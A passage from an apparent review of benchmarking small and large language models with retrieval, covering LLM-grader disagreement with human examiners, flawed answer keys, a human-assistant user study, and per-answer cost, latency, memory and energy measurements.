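Grading by a language model worked badly for long legal texts. In the written part of the Polish exam, GPT-4o and the official examining committee graded the same three judgments.

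| Written judgment (out of 100) | Examining committee | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 37 | 88 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 30 | 90 |
| Bielik 11B | 8 | 85 |

The committee gave every model 0 of 30 points for its use of legal provisions, while GPT-4o gave each 28. GPT-4.1 led the small model by 29 points in the committee's grading and by 3 in GPT-4o's. A study that relied on the automated grader would have concluded that model size hardly matters. To catch such disagreements, experts should grade a sample from each of the four runs without knowing which model wrote the answers.

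Multiple-choice answer keys can be wrong. All 12 models missed the same 107 of the 3,076 medical questions. Claude Opus 5.5 reviewed the keys for those questions and judged 65 to be wrong, outdated, ambiguous or open to another defensible answer. Removing the doubtful questions hardly changed the ranking. However, outdated keys are a particular problem for testing retrieval, because a model that follows a current guideline would be marked wrong.

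### People working with assistants of different sizes

An institution ultimately cares how well its staff do with an assistant. Froma and colleagues tested how well people do with one in a May 2026 study. They recruited 120 people online, none with aviation experience, and excluded eight who had used outside tools. The remaining 112 each answered nine questions with the flight manual and a chat assistant side by side, and earned a bonus for correct answers. The assistant ran on Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B or Llama 3.3 70B, and participants did not know which.

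At every model size, people using a model as an assistant did better than the same model did alone when it was given the question once with retrieval. Many participants pasted the question into the chat. If that failed, they split it into parts or added context, much as an automatic system rewrites a query.

Froma and colleagues compared the three groups using a statistical model that accounts for differences in people's skill and question difficulty. People with the 8B or 70B assistant scored significantly higher than people with the 3B one. The 8B and 70B groups did not differ significantly (p = 0.354), and the researchers conclude that working with a person eliminated the performance difference between these two sizes.

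The evidence does not fully support that conclusion. The researchers set no equivalence margin and used only nine questions about one manual. Participants consulted the manual for about a third of their answers, and no group used the manual alone, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the assistant. The three models also come from different Llama releases, which may have affected the results.

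The 3B assistant was the least accurate, but users gave it 7.0 on a combined usability score, close to the 70B assistant's 7.7 and well above the 8B assistant's 4.4. User satisfaction is therefore not a reliable measure of accuracy.

### Counting tokens, delay, memory and energy

Parameter count is a poor measure of what a model costs to run. Nananukul and Kejriwal recorded each model's cost at hosted-service prices. Qwen 3.5 9B cost $1.09 per thousand correct answers, more than three times as much as DeepSeek V4 Flash, which has 284B parameters and cost $0.32. Qwen used about three times as many tokens, mostly for reasoning. Llama 3.1 8B cost only $0.08 but answered far fewer questions correctly. Costs would differ on an institution's own machines, but long reasoning would still raise them.

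The energy needed to process added passages depends on the hardware. *The Cost of Context* (2026) reports that, with well-optimized software, generating one token takes roughly 750 to 850 times as much energy as processing one token of the prompt. At that rate, 3,000 tokens of passages use about as much energy as four generated tokens. On a data-center card, the passages therefore add little to a small model's energy use, but reasoning for thousands of tokens can easily cancel the energy savings from its size.

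Retrieval still slows generation somewhat. *RAGMark* (2026) found that adding ten passages raised the time to generate an answer from 84 to 204 milliseconds for an 8B model and from 42 to 69 milliseconds for a 1B model. The search took less than 35 milliseconds.

The balance is different on a Raspberry Pi 5, a computer the size of a credit card. *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge* (2026) found that with three or more retrieved passages, reading the prompt took 89% to 95% of the model's time, probably because the device, unlike a data-center card, cannot process many tokens in parallel.

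| Raspberry Pi 5 with retrieval | 3B model | 7B model |
|---|---|---|
| Median time per question | 22 seconds | 50 seconds |
| Energy per question | 174 joules | 399 joules |
| Memory after the first question | 3.8 GiB | 8.7 GiB |

The larger model was also more reliable. Raising the number of passages from three to five slowed the system down. The system also declined more of the answerable questions (31%, up from 13%), and fewer of its answers were correct (75%, down from 86%).

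The full cost of a run covers every token in the prompt and reply, including hidden reasoning, plus repeated searches and calls to helper models. It also includes memory for the search index and embedding model, and the one-time work of building the index. Dividing the total by the number of correct answers makes the four runs comparable. The large model without documents should be included, because on some exams it may give more correct answers per dollar than a small model that needs long passages, several searches and a helper model.
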